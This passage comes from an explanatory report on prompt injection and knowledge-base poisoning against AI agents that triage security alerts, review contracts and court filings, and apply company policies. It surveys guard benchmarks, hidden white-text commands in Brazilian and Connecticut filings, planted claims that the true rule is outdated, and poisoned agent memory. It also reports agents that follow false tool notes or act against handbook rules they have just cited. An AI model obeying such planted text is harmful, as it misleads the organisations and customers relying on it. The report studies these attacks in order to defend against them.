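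The harm h also grows while an intrusion goes unnoticed. An intruder who copies 1,000 customer files an hour has 24,000 after a day and 168,000 after a week, whereas the loss from an €80 refund stays at €80. Elastic writes that AI has helped attackers cut the time from first access to data theft from days to hours, so an investigation that starts a day late may be too late to prevent the theft.

### Limiting what the model may dismiss

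Fixed queries are the safest way to close routine alerts, because they don't follow instructions in planted text. For alerts about a network address, Elastic runs up to 16 queries, including one that checks for a recent low-risk login from the same address. Elastic Security Labs' *Generative AI* (2026) lists prompt injection among the failures that queries avoid, along with invented facts and inconsistent reasoning. A query may still wrongly close an alert if an intruder works from an employee's stolen laptop, because the address is familiar.

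A severity floor covers both kinds of mistake. The security team gives certain alerts a minimum severity, and ordinary software sets

final severity = max(model's severity, floor)

so the model can raise the severity but can't push it below the floor. Any alert whose floor is "high" must go to a person, whatever a model or query concludes. Suitable cases include a new administrator account, deleted backups or activity on the payroll server. The floor has to depend on facts the intruder doesn't write, such as which rule fired and which machine it concerns. If it depended on the username or the text of a request, an intruder could choose words that avoid it.

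None of these experiments tested a severity floor, so the argument for it is based on how it works. Its drawback is that people must read more false alarms. If 1,000 of 10,000 monthly alerts had a high floor and each took 15 minutes to review, analysts would spend 250 hours a month on them. An intruder could also set off many such alerts to keep the analysts busy. A floor doesn't help when an attack starts with a minor alert, so the team also has to check some of the alerts that the model closes.

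Replacing raw text with structured fields helps most when the fields contain none of the intruder's words. Pandey and Bhujang only labelled the fields, and the average attack success rate stayed at 17.3%. Elastic passes selected fields to its triage agent, mainly to save money, but these can include usernames and typed commands, which an intruder can write. Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes text that outsiders could have written, and in their tests it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their work.

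Removing text is harder in a security centre than in software maintenance, because the intruder's words are often the evidence. An attempt to break into a database may be visible only in the web address the intruder requested. A fixed detector can check the address against known attacks and give the model only the result, while an analyst can still open the original. But the detector will miss new kinds of attack, for which the model's judgement would be most useful.

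Read-only access prevents harmful repairs but not wrong verdicts. Nakajima found that a restricted role stopped attacks that misused the forensic agent's tools, but not text that hid evidence or blamed something harmless. The restriction has to be enforced through permissions, not just a prompt. When Shah's prompt told the models not to carry out fixes, most stopped executing the planted commands completely, but Llama 3.3 70B still executed 30% of them.

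In an August 2026 post, Elastic makes the stronger claim that giving one of its agents no tools ensures that planted text can't override its behaviour. Without tools, the agent can't take a harmful action itself. But GPT-4o-mini also had no tools in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, and it still called real attacks benign. When other software closes alerts based on a model's verdict, a wrong verdict is enough to get a real attack dismissed.

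### Checking closed alerts

Sampling means that people re-examine some of the closed alerts, chosen at random. If they check a share s of them, and an intrusion caused n wrongly closed alerts, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share checked | 1 wrongly closed alert | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

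Sampling is therefore likely to catch an intrusion that triggers many alerts but likely to miss one that triggers only a few. It also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose a centre checks 250 of the 5,000 alerts its agent closed in a month, which takes about 62 hours at 15 minutes each. Even if all 250 closures were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or about 60 missed alerts. A centre can get more from the same hours by checking a larger share of the alerts that concern important machines or contain unusually long text. It should check them daily, because a monthly review could come weeks after the theft.

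A human reviewer should judge an alert before seeing the AI's verdict. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators in security centres, Antipov (2026) reports that analysts who had been told by an AI that an event was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint.

Elastic says its AI verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct after it gave the agents more background. It measured this by comparing each verdict with the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. The analysts could see the verdict first and accept it with one click, so some of the agreement may reflect trust in the AI rather than accuracy. The figure matters because the team now lets the AI close 12% of cases on its own, according to an article by Elastic engineer Musquez. The article also breaks down accuracy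 by confidence level.

A wrongly dismissed alert can also affect later ones. Elastic's agents read how analysts closed cases under the same rule during the previous 30 days, and are instructed in their prompt to treat the analysts' reasons as the truth. If an analyst accepts a verdict distorted by planted text, that closure becomes a reason to dismiss the next alert of the same kind. If the team finds a wrong closure in a sample, it therefore has to correct the stored record and reopen later cases that relied on it.

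## Contracts and court filings that address the AI reader

A company that receives a draft contract knows that the other side wrote it, whereas a security team seldom knows who put text in its logs. If the company has an AI agent check the draft, the agent reads text written by a party that wants a signature and gains if the agent overlooks a problem.

In compliance reading, a model receives a document and a list of questions or rules, and reports what the document contains, what it lacks and which rules it breaks. For example, a customer might ask whether a software supplier commits to measurable service levels, such as a maximum time to repair a fault. If the model answers wrongly, the customer may not find out until the software fails.

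### Two bank document readers

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype for Austria's Erste Bank that runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and checks corporate loan files against the bank's lending policy. An agent first reads the policy's 90 paragraphs and turns those that specify what a file must contain into structured rules. Experts can inspect these rules before use, which matters because a false rule would distort every later check. The agent then compares each file with one rule at a time and gives one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information or manual review. A policy exception is a departure from the rules that the bank may allow but that must be declared in the file.

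Voboril tested 36 rules on 11 real loan files, for a total of 396 checks. The verdict was "compliant" in 290 of them, "policy exception" in 41, "non-compliant" in 38, "missing information" in 25 and "manual review" in two. The prototype found 11 of 13 known exceptions and some that staff had overlooked. With only 13 known exceptions, the true detection rate could be from about 55% to 98%. An expert examined only selected findings, so the false positive rate is unknown.

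Both misses came from ordinary text in the files that nobody had planted. One file already mentioned the exception, so the model marked the rule as compliant. The other lacked covenants (a borrower's promises to keep within certain limits) for the current loan but listed some from an earlier one, and the model couldn't identify which loan they belonged to. The bank's account managers write these files, so a borrower has less control over them than over a contract.

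"Compliant" also covers rules that don't apply, for instance because the company's total assets are below a threshold. An understated figure could therefore make a rule seem not to apply, and the report would show the same verdict as if the file satisfied it. With a separate "not applicable" verdict and the figure behind it, a reviewer would know what to check.

Germany's central bank accepts securities as collateral only if their prospectuses, which can run to hundreds of pages, meet certain criteria. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tested a system that checks six of them, such as an accepted currency and full repayment at maturity. For four of the criteria, the model first extracts a value and an exact quote from the prospectus. A second call then judges the value without access to the rest of the document,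 and ordinary code combines the results. An instruction injected into the prospectus would reach the second call only if the first call had copied it. The researchers chose this design to reduce the model's reliance on prior knowledge about an issuer, and they tested no attacks.

Of the securities that the better model, Command-R, accepted, 91% were eligible. That sounds safer than it is, because about 71% of the test documents were eligible to begin with. The published scores imply that the system accepted somewhere between 13% and 20% of the ineligible ones. (The range is wide because the reported accuracy doesn't quite fit the stated number of eligible documents.)

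In this system, a prospectus fails if the model finds no accepted currency in it, so an issuer gains nothing by making the model overlook a passage about currency. In contract review, however, a result such as "no unlimited liability found" often reassures the reader, so a dishonest drafter only has to make the model miss the clause.

### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

Contracts set out what each party must do, which terms override others and which earlier agreements no longer apply. A guard that looks for commands and overrides will therefore find many in a legitimate contract.

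Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, published the first false positive rates for prompt injection guards on contracts. All three work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, which stands to gain if buyers distrust general-purpose guards. The guards did badly both on 683 private contracts, which outsiders can't check, and on 510 from CUAD, a public collection of contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator.

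The guards are small open-weight classifiers that can't process a whole contract at once. The researchers split each contract into pieces, usually of 512 tokens, and counted it as flagged if any piece scored above the vendor's threshold. The median contract had 13 pieces. If a guard wrongly flags each piece with probability p, independently of the others, the false positive rate for such a contract is

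1 − (1 − p)^13

An error rate of 1% per piece becomes 12% per contract, and 5% becomes 49%.

To test detection, the researchers added text to 60 contracts from each collection and compared each altered contract with its original. The last two columns show roughly how often the altered contract got the higher score, for attacks and for harmless additions. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Guard | False positives, private | False positives, public | Attack, public | Harmless addition, public |
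|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
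| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Five text patterns | 0.3% | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Two guards flagged every public contract. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, but it detected attacks no better than chance. Horizon Labs' guard, trained on injections in documents, reacted to attacks most reliably but also often reacted to harmless additions. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 100 times as many private contracts as v1, so a newer version isn't necessarily better.

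The five text patterns, a simple search for well-known override phrases, caught two of the nine attack texts (22%) with almost no false positives. No guard did as well on both measures. However, if a company reset the guards' thresholds to allow 1% false positives, the Horizon Labs guard would catch 38.0% of attacks in the private contracts and 31.5% in the public ones, which is more than the patterns caught but still leaves most attacks undetected.

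Heimann and colleagues also wrote 504 sentences that varied an instruction's wording independently of what it asks for. Most of the eleven guards reacted to the wording. Adding one famous override phrase raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. Seven guards gave a lower score when the sentence named an AI system as its reader, although naming an AI reader should make a sentence in a contract more suspicious.

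Instructions that read like contract clauses were the hardest to detect. No guard that let most clean contracts through recognised more than two of five such instructions, even without a contract around them. Guards could also miss plainly worded orders when other text surrounded them. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of four such orders on their own, but flagged them only 2% of the time inside a contract.

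Some guards' scores varied almost entirely with which contract the researchers used, rather than with the text they added to it. A business with long or unusually formatted contracts could therefore face delays even when its contracts contain no attack.

### Orders to the reviewer and claims about scope

The nine attack texts in these figures are instructions to the AI reader to give a certain answer, leave out a subject or cite only one clause. One type imitates a leftover drafting note. Real contracts contain such notes by accident, so the drafter can claim that this one was also left in by mistake.

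Three other texts claim that lawyers for both sides have already settled the matter, or that a separate letter covers it and it falls outside the review. Because these texts give no orders, they are closer to data injection, and no guard usefully detected them. Legitimate contracts also refer to side letters and earlier approvals, so the company needs to corroborate such claims, as with Birch's rebate. It can ask for the letter or call its own lawyer.

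The researchers then gave the same screening job to two general models, asking them whether a passage was aimed at an automated reader and how it would affect the review. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every attacked contract higher than its original version. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, came close but flagged about 80% of contracts that contained a harmless request for AI readers to include the contract's true date. Opus flagged none of those. Both models caught some of the false claims about scope, and Haiku caught more.

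The zero false positives for Opus call for some caution because the researchers probably tested the Claude models on only 60 contracts from each collection. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of the full collections of 683 and 510 gives those rates. Zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. The same team wrote the attacks and the detection prompt, which may have helped the models.

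Running Opus on every contract is expensive, so the researchers tried a cascade in which Haiku screens everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. The cost per contract is

s + q × l

where s is the price of screening a contract with the small model, l the price with the large one, and q the share of contracts that the small model passes on. If s is 15% of l and q is 1%, the cascade costs 16% as much as the large model alone. In the study, it cost 6.5 times less than Opus. It caught 90.0% of the attacks, with no false positives and no flags on the harmless request. Simply ignoring Haiku's less confident flags was worse, with 84.4% of attacks caught and 65% of the harmless requests still flagged.

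Opus reads only what Haiku flags, so the cascade can remove Haiku's mistaken flags but can't catch attacks that Haiku misses. The measured cost is for clean contracts. If drafters start adding harmless notes to AI readers, q will rise and the saving will shrink.

The study measures only detection, not how often planted text would change a contract reviewer's answer. The researchers know of few real cases, but better-documented ones have come from the courts.

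### Hidden orders in Brazilian petitions

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers representing a worker in a suit against an employer for hiding white text on a white background in a petition. Galileu, an AI system the court uses to help judges draft decisions, detected the hidden text and blocked it before processing. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, call the fine the first reported court sanction for prompt injection.

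The text told an AI reader to contest the petition only superficially and to leave its documents unchallenged. Bush and Gray describe Galileu as the target, but the employer, as defendant, would be the one contesting the petition, so the command would make more sense if it was aimed at software used by the employer's lawyers. The court held that the lawyers who inserted the command broke their duty of good faith, whether or not it worked. The court fined them about R$84,000 (roughly $16,500), a tenth of the claim's value, and referred them to the bar.

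The hidden text did not decide the case. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* reports that the employer never responded to the claim, so there was no defence to weaken. The worker won in part because of that default, according to a commentary from OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso.

More sanctions followed. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 over hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused to suspend the decision, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The Paraíba bar then suspended two lawyers during an investigation, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026). Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the bar in Rondônia also suspended a lawyer during an investigation. In October, Maia (2026)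 reported in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had imposed a R$5,000 fine on a lawyer whose client was accused over the attempted coup of 8 January 2023.

Brazilian courts have started to issue guidance. A technical note from TRT-7, a regional labour court, describes the risk as no longer hypothetical and lists attachments, file metadata, comments and images as places where instructions can appear. A note from CIJMG (2026), a body of the Minas Gerais courts, treats hidden prompts as procedural fraud and argues that the best barrier is a judge who stays in control of the tool. In the Parauapebas case, however, software stopped the text, which is a reason not to rely on judges alone.

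### White space in a Connecticut motion

In the Connecticut case, Matthew Elliott was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. In July 2026, he filed a motion that contained tiny white text. According to the court's decision, quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the text instructed AI systems to produce only output that favoured Elliott and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader found the text after noticing unusual white space while reading the file on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026).

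Spader ordered Elliott to explain the text. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing, and told the court that the original text was an audit of its AI systems and the later messages were a joke. Spader did not believe the explanation. Elliott repeated the audit argument to Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, saying that nothing happened if no AI read the motion, and that the audit had succeeded if one did. But an instruction to agree with the motion could have changed the ruling. A hidden request for a harmless word would have revealed an AI reader equally well.

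The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text didn't affect any ruling. Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and compared the text to a secret message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. On 6 August he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper, but the lawsuit can continue. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work.

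Connecticut had adopted an AI rule in June, but it only requires people to verify what AI tools produce. Spader pointed out that the rule doesn't cover someone who manipulates a tool's input, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. He cited the Brazilian decision in support, after translating it with Google's Gemini.

In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, Lee and Wood (2026) compare these two cases with a test on Vincent, an AI research assistant for lawyers. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document, disguised as a witness quotation. When Vincent extracted the document's quotations, it displayed a fake login page that would have sent a lawyer's password to an attacker. The provider has fixed the flaw. Lee and Wood conclude that the danger depends on whether anything screens a document before the model reads it, and on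 what the model's output can do.

As with wrongly dismissed alerts, the known cases are a biased sample, because courts can only punish text that someone finds.

All these filings relied on text that people couldn't see, so a tool that reads only the visible page would have ignored it. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* claims that the company's own legal assistant, which reads Word and PDF files through OCR, ignores such text. Murray's comparison of the displayed page with the extracted text would expose the hidden text. Neither method would help against the contract clauses that Heimann and colleagues tested, because those are visible.

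### Safeguards for contract review

None of these studies tested the following four safeguards against planted text, so the case for them rests on how they work.

The easiest safeguard to add is a quoted clause for every finding, as in the German central bank's system. Ordinary software can then check that the quote appears in the document, which catches invented findings. The check has to tolerate scanning errors, since Heimann and colleagues found words with stray spaces in 90% of the private contracts they sampled and in all of the public ones. But it has to be stricter with numbers, because a common text-matching method treats $10,000 and $100,000 as nearly the same, as Hamotskyi and colleagues note.

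A genuine quote can still mislead. If a planted clause claims that lawyers have already approved the liability terms, the model may quote it as the reason for its answer. A lawyer who reads the quote will at least see how weak the reason is. But a dishonest drafter often wants the model to answer that something is missing, and then there is no clause to quote.

The company therefore needs a separate check for missing clauses. A program can split the contract into clauses and have a model label the subject of each one without access to the rest. A statement in clause 30 that service levels are out of scope then can't affect how the model labels clause 12, which contains them. If the main review finds no service levels but the model labels clause 12 as service levels, a person reads that clause. This check requires more model calls, and the model may mislabel a clause that depends on a definition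 elsewhere.

Comparing the returned contract with the draft the company last approved reveals both hidden and visible additions. Software lists every difference, so a new sentence about AI reviewers shows up even if it reads like ordinary legal language. The comparison must use the full extracted text, because the other side can switch off the word processor's change tracking. This method doesn't help when the other side supplies the first draft, because the company can then only compare it with its own standard terms, and almost everything will differ.

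Lawyers normally concentrate on the problems a tool reports, but an attacker wants it to report none, so they also have to check some of the "no issue" results. At Erste Bank, the prototype gave about 26 "compliant" verdicts per file, and checking each for five minutes would take more than two hours. A company could instead pick the five questions where a mistake would cost most, such as unlimited liability or automatic renewal, and have a lawyer answer them from the contract itself. That takes about 25 minutes, and a drafter hiding an expensive term will probably put it in a clause that one of those questions covers.

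## False rules in a company's policy documents

A false rule in a company's own policy documents affects every case the rule covers until someone finds it, whereas a misleading clause in a contract affects only the review of that contract. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and someone adds a page to its internal wiki that says 60. The support agent may then grant refunds it should refuse, even to customers who know nothing about the page. A reviewer who checks those refunds against the wiki page will find nothing wrong.

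Researchers call this knowledge-base poisoning. A knowledge base is the collection of documents that an agent searches for answers. The attacker needs a way to add text to it, such as a stolen employee account or an outside source that the company copies automatically. An employee who forgets to delete an old draft can cause the same mistake.

### How a rule reaches the model

A company's policies are usually too long to give the model with every question, so software picks out the parts that seem relevant. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the basic version has four steps:

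1. Software splits the documents into passages of, say, 100 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores these lists in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a list of numbers, and the software fetches the passages whose lists are closest to it.
4. The language model receives the question and the fetched passages, and answers from them.

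Closeness measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether the passage is true or who approved it.

A false passage does harm only if the software fetches it and the model then follows it instead of the true one. The probabilities of these two steps are e and f in the loss formula. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows how much fetching matters. When the researchers put a planted page directly into an agent's search results, the agent gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. When the agent had to find the page among more than 100,000 documents, the rate was 22.9% with the model gpt-oss-120B. The questions were so hard that this model answered only 21.9% correctly without planted pages, so the false page often had little competition.

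### One planted passage and four designs

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, made the competition fairer by using only questions for which an ordinary search also found a correct passage. The May 2026 study covers 921 factual questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages and four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini:

- Plain retrieval fetches ten passages once and answers from them.
- Agentic retrieval lets the model search as often as it likes.
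- In the debate design, ten model calls each read one passage and argue, and another call writes the answer.
- In the recursive design, the model writes code to sort through whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages.

Korn planted one passage per question. One version only stated a false answer. The other was written to be retrieved, and claimed that sources with the true answer were outdated. The table covers questions that each design answered correctly without planted text, and counts only cases where the planted passage reached the model.

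| Design | Simple false statement | Claim that the truth is outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Agentic retrieval looks like a good choice against old drafts and honest mistakes. It took a median of 11 seconds per answer, compared with 6.4 for plain retrieval and 79.5 for the recursive design. The recursive design did best against the deliberate attack, but its planted passage was one among thousands instead of one among ten, so Korn couldn't tell how much of the result was due to the design itself. The debate gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without planted text, possibly because Korn's version differs from the original.

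A company could see higher rates than these because GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the Wikipedia answers in training, but not one shop's return period. The true rule may also appear in only one passage, while a well-known fact appears in many.

### Why "the old rule is outdated" works

Policies change, so an operator may well tell an agent to prefer the most recent text. An attacker can exploit this by planting a page that says the shop has extended its return period from 30 days to 60. The true page doesn't contradict this claim, and neither do other pages with the 30-day rule, because the agent would expect to find that rule on pages written before the change. If the agent judges recency from the text, it also relies on a date that the attacker wrote.

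In Korn's results over all questions, plain retrieval gave the planted answer 50.2 percentage points more often with the "outdated" passage than with the simple false statement. About 18 of those points came from the software fetching the passage more often, and about 32 from the wording being more persuasive. With agentic retrieval, the difference was 34.5 points, of which 30 came from the more persuasive wording.

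In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea against systems that check passages for conflicts before answering. Their planted text presented the false answer as a recent development and left the older facts intact. The table shows how often five models gave only the planted answer when asked 100 factual questions.

| Model | No conflict check | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | Debate |
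|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 58% | 80% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 71% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 25% | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 58% | 15% | 78% | 18% |

AstuteRAG prompts the model for its existing knowledge and compares that with the passages, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 did so well with it. The comparison doesn't help with a return period the model has never seen. FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection. The debate's rates are low partly because GPT-5.2 failed to answer some questions. It got only 36% of these questions right in a debate without planted text.

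The update story was the most effective of four attacks in 35 of 45 combinations of model, conflict check and question set. Neither study reports testing an explicit instruction to prefer recent text, which would presumably make the story more effective.

### An attack on a system that follows written rules

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an agent that has to obey written policies. The agent directs drones and ground robots in a military simulation, and its knowledge base has 60 rules covering workflow, rules of engagement and capabilities. For each command, the software fetches the three closest rules and gives them to the model, Llama 3.2.

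One planted rule, worded to resemble many kinds of command, was among the three rules that reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands, or 85%. Five planted rules filled an average of 2.65 of the three places. The 85% estimates e, the rate at which a planted rule reaches the model, not the share of decisions that changed.

The attacker in this study can write to the knowledge base and knows the embedding model and the categories. A dishonest employee might have the same access, but most outsiders would first have to break in. A company's knowledge base may also contain thousands of passages, which makes it harder for one false rule to come up for every question. But someone who wants refunds only needs it to come up for questions about returns. The 85% therefore doesn't apply to a company, though a single entry can probably still be enough.

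The researchers' defence combines two detectors. The first learns what the legitimate rules look like and flags unusual ones. The second finds a rule's distance to its nearest neighbour in each of the three categories, and calculates

spread = largest distance − smallest distance

A legitimate rule is close to its own category and far from the others, so its spread is large, above 0.20 in this knowledge base. The planted rules mixed the vocabulary of all three categories and had spreads below 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.17, the defence caught all 24 planted rules and flagged none of the 60 legitimate ones.

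This perfect score is weak evidence that the defence would work in a company. The researchers set the cutoff in the gap they had observed between the two groups. They also measured false positives on the same 60 rules they had used to train the first detector, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would block a genuine new rule. A false rule about returns would resemble other rules about returns, so it would have a normal spread. The researchers leave such attacks to future work.

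The simulation scores the runs by comparing the fetched rules with a verified copy of the knowledge base. A company with such a copy could have the agent read its rules from that copy instead.

### False policy notes in tool results

False rules can also reach an agent through its tools. A tool's reply may include a note from its maintainers, and an old or planted note can state a policy that doesn't exist. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) added such notes to tool results in 197 simulated tasks. Each note stated a rule that conflicted with the user's request and favoured a different function.

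Eleven models, including versions of Qwen3 and xLAM 2, called that function in 27.8% of tasks on average, with rates from 17.3% for Watt Tool 8B to 41.1% for Qwen3 32B. A confident false claim from the user worked more often, in 36.3% of tasks, but affects only that user's conversation, whereas a false note can affect everyone whose agent uses the tool.

Even in tasks that the agents completed correctly both with and without the note, they called the unnecessary function 14.5% of the time. A company that checks only the final result would miss these calls. Waqas and colleagues did not test any remedy.

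Giving the agent the true policy as well may not stop it from following a false one. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow a long company handbook, found that a plausible message in the simulated workplace could lead an agent to ignore the rule on whether it was allowed to obey that message. None of the messages was an attack. The failing agents found the handbook and cited its sections, and they often carried out the check that a rule required but then acted against the result.

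### Policies saved in an agent's memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can save a false policy and apply it weeks later, when it can no longer see the source document. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested this in June on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They planted text in material such as web pages, emails and files, then checked whether the agent saved it and, if so, whether it influenced a later session.

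| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: followed later, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: followed later, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact or policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |

A false fact or policy has about a 0.5% chance of affecting a later session in OpenClaw and a 27% chance in HERMES, based on multiplying the probabilities of the two steps. Both systems used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

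Guards were much worse at detecting plausible entries than obvious ones. The best of the four, PromptArmor, detected 84.4% of attacks that left clear signs in the text, such as an order to save something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues propose recording where each memory entry came from so that the agent can give less weight to entries from outsiders, but they didn't test this. A company can also require its agents to look up the current rule each time rather than take it from memory.

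### A small store of signed rules

The best place to look up a rule is a single store of approved rules, separate from the documents that the agent searches. The person responsible for a policy approves each rule, and software adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the rule's text with a secret key. Another program checks the signature before it gives the rule to the agent, and the check fails if anyone has changed a character. A wiki page, a tool note or a memory entry has no valid signature, so the program never presents it as a rule. None of these studies tested signed rules, and the argument for them is based on how signatures work.

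The store of rules can be small. The simulated airline in *Context2Agent Bench* has more than 10,000 internal documents and chats, but only 21 rules govern its support work at the start and 32 at the end. One or two people could approve that many rules, whereas restricting who may edit all the documents would hinder everyone's work.

A signature proves who approved a rule, but not that the rule applies to the case. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, planted documents that stated real rules along with their limits, and led models to apply the rules beyond those limits. For example, a shop's agent might give consumers a 60-day return period meant only for business customers. The models gave the planted answer 70.8% of the time. A separate check of whether the rule applied cut this to 16.4%, while accuracy on questions where the rule did apply fell only from 85.1%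 to 82.1%. For 76.2% of the wrong answers, the same model correctly answered that the rule didn't apply when asked about it. A signed rule should therefore name the customers and products it covers, so software can compare them with the order.

### Dates and limits in code

Each signed rule also needs a version number and a start date. For a purchase on day t, ordinary software then selects

the highest signed version with start date ≤ t

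and a page that calls the old rule outdated has no influence on the choice. The version number also stops an attacker from bringing back an old rule whose signature is still valid. The company has to decide whether t is the day of the purchase or the day of the refund request, because the two can fall under different versions.

The agent may still read the false wiki page while looking for something else, and the handbook test suggests it may follow what the page says. The refund function should therefore take the return period from the store itself. For more complicated policies, *Think Before You Act* (2026) has a model turn the written policy into code that checks each change an agent tries to make. After a round of improvements, the code wrongly flagged 1.4% of correct changes in new airline tasks, down from 11.3%. Code written from a false policy will enforce it, so the company has to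 check the policy's signature before generating the code.

Restricting edits protects the policy store itself. The restrictions should cover deletions as well as additions, because undocumented gaps in the rules caused severe failures with every model in *Context2Agent Bench*. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one dishonest or deceived employee to change a rule, but it also delays urgent changes, and the agent keeps applying the old rule until they are approved.

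### Conflict alerts and fixed test cases

The evidence for adding an alert on conflicting passages is poor. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 40 rules for writing secure software, with Llama 3.3 70B as the model. The detector caught every planted instruction but missed every added contradiction and every subtle weakening of a rule. It caught 58% of swapped names and values, but about 17 of its 24 alerts in that test were for cases whose own rule was unchanged. In some of those cases, the system may have retrieved an altered rule along with the unchanged one.

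Text written as an update is even harder to catch this way. The planted passages in *PURPOSE* scored between 1.1 and 1.3 on a 0-to-3 scale for conflict with known facts, while three older attacks scored between 2.0 and 2.9. Genuine policy changes also conflict with the old text, so alerts are most useful when someone edits a document, because its owner can say at once whether the change is intended.

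Fixed test cases check what the agent does, wherever the false rule came from. The company writes cases with known correct outcomes and reruns them after every change to the documents, tools or memory. *Context2Agent Bench* has useful patterns for such cases. Some of its cases come in pairs with the same opening message but different correct outcomes, so an agent that always gives the same answer fails one case in each pair. Others sit on either side of a limit, such as delays of 179 and 180 minutes. For the shop, returns on days 30 and 31 would expose the false 60-day rule.

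Suppose the shop gets 500 return requests a day, 25 of them between days 31 and 60, and the false rule misleads the agent in 30% of those 25. At €80 per refund, the shop loses €600 a day, or €54,000 if nobody notices for 90 days. A nightly test could limit the loss to about a day's refunds. One run of the day-31 case would find the problem only 30% of the time, but ten independent runs would find it 97% (1 − 0.7^10).

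Such tests miss a false rule that affects only cases they don't include, such as returns of one expensive product. They also need new expected outcomes whenever the company itself changes a rule. Someone other than the rule's editor should enter these outcomes, because an attacker who can change both the rule and its test can make the false rule pass.

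## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text

A store of signed rules separates one kind of trusted text from everything else an agent reads. For a more general separation, developers can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved content, or build software around the model that prevents those instructions from triggering actions.

### Training the model

Developers train a model on examples where a document contains a stray instruction and the correct response is to continue the user's task. Some also mark which part of the input is the user's request and which is data, so that the model learns to obey only the request.

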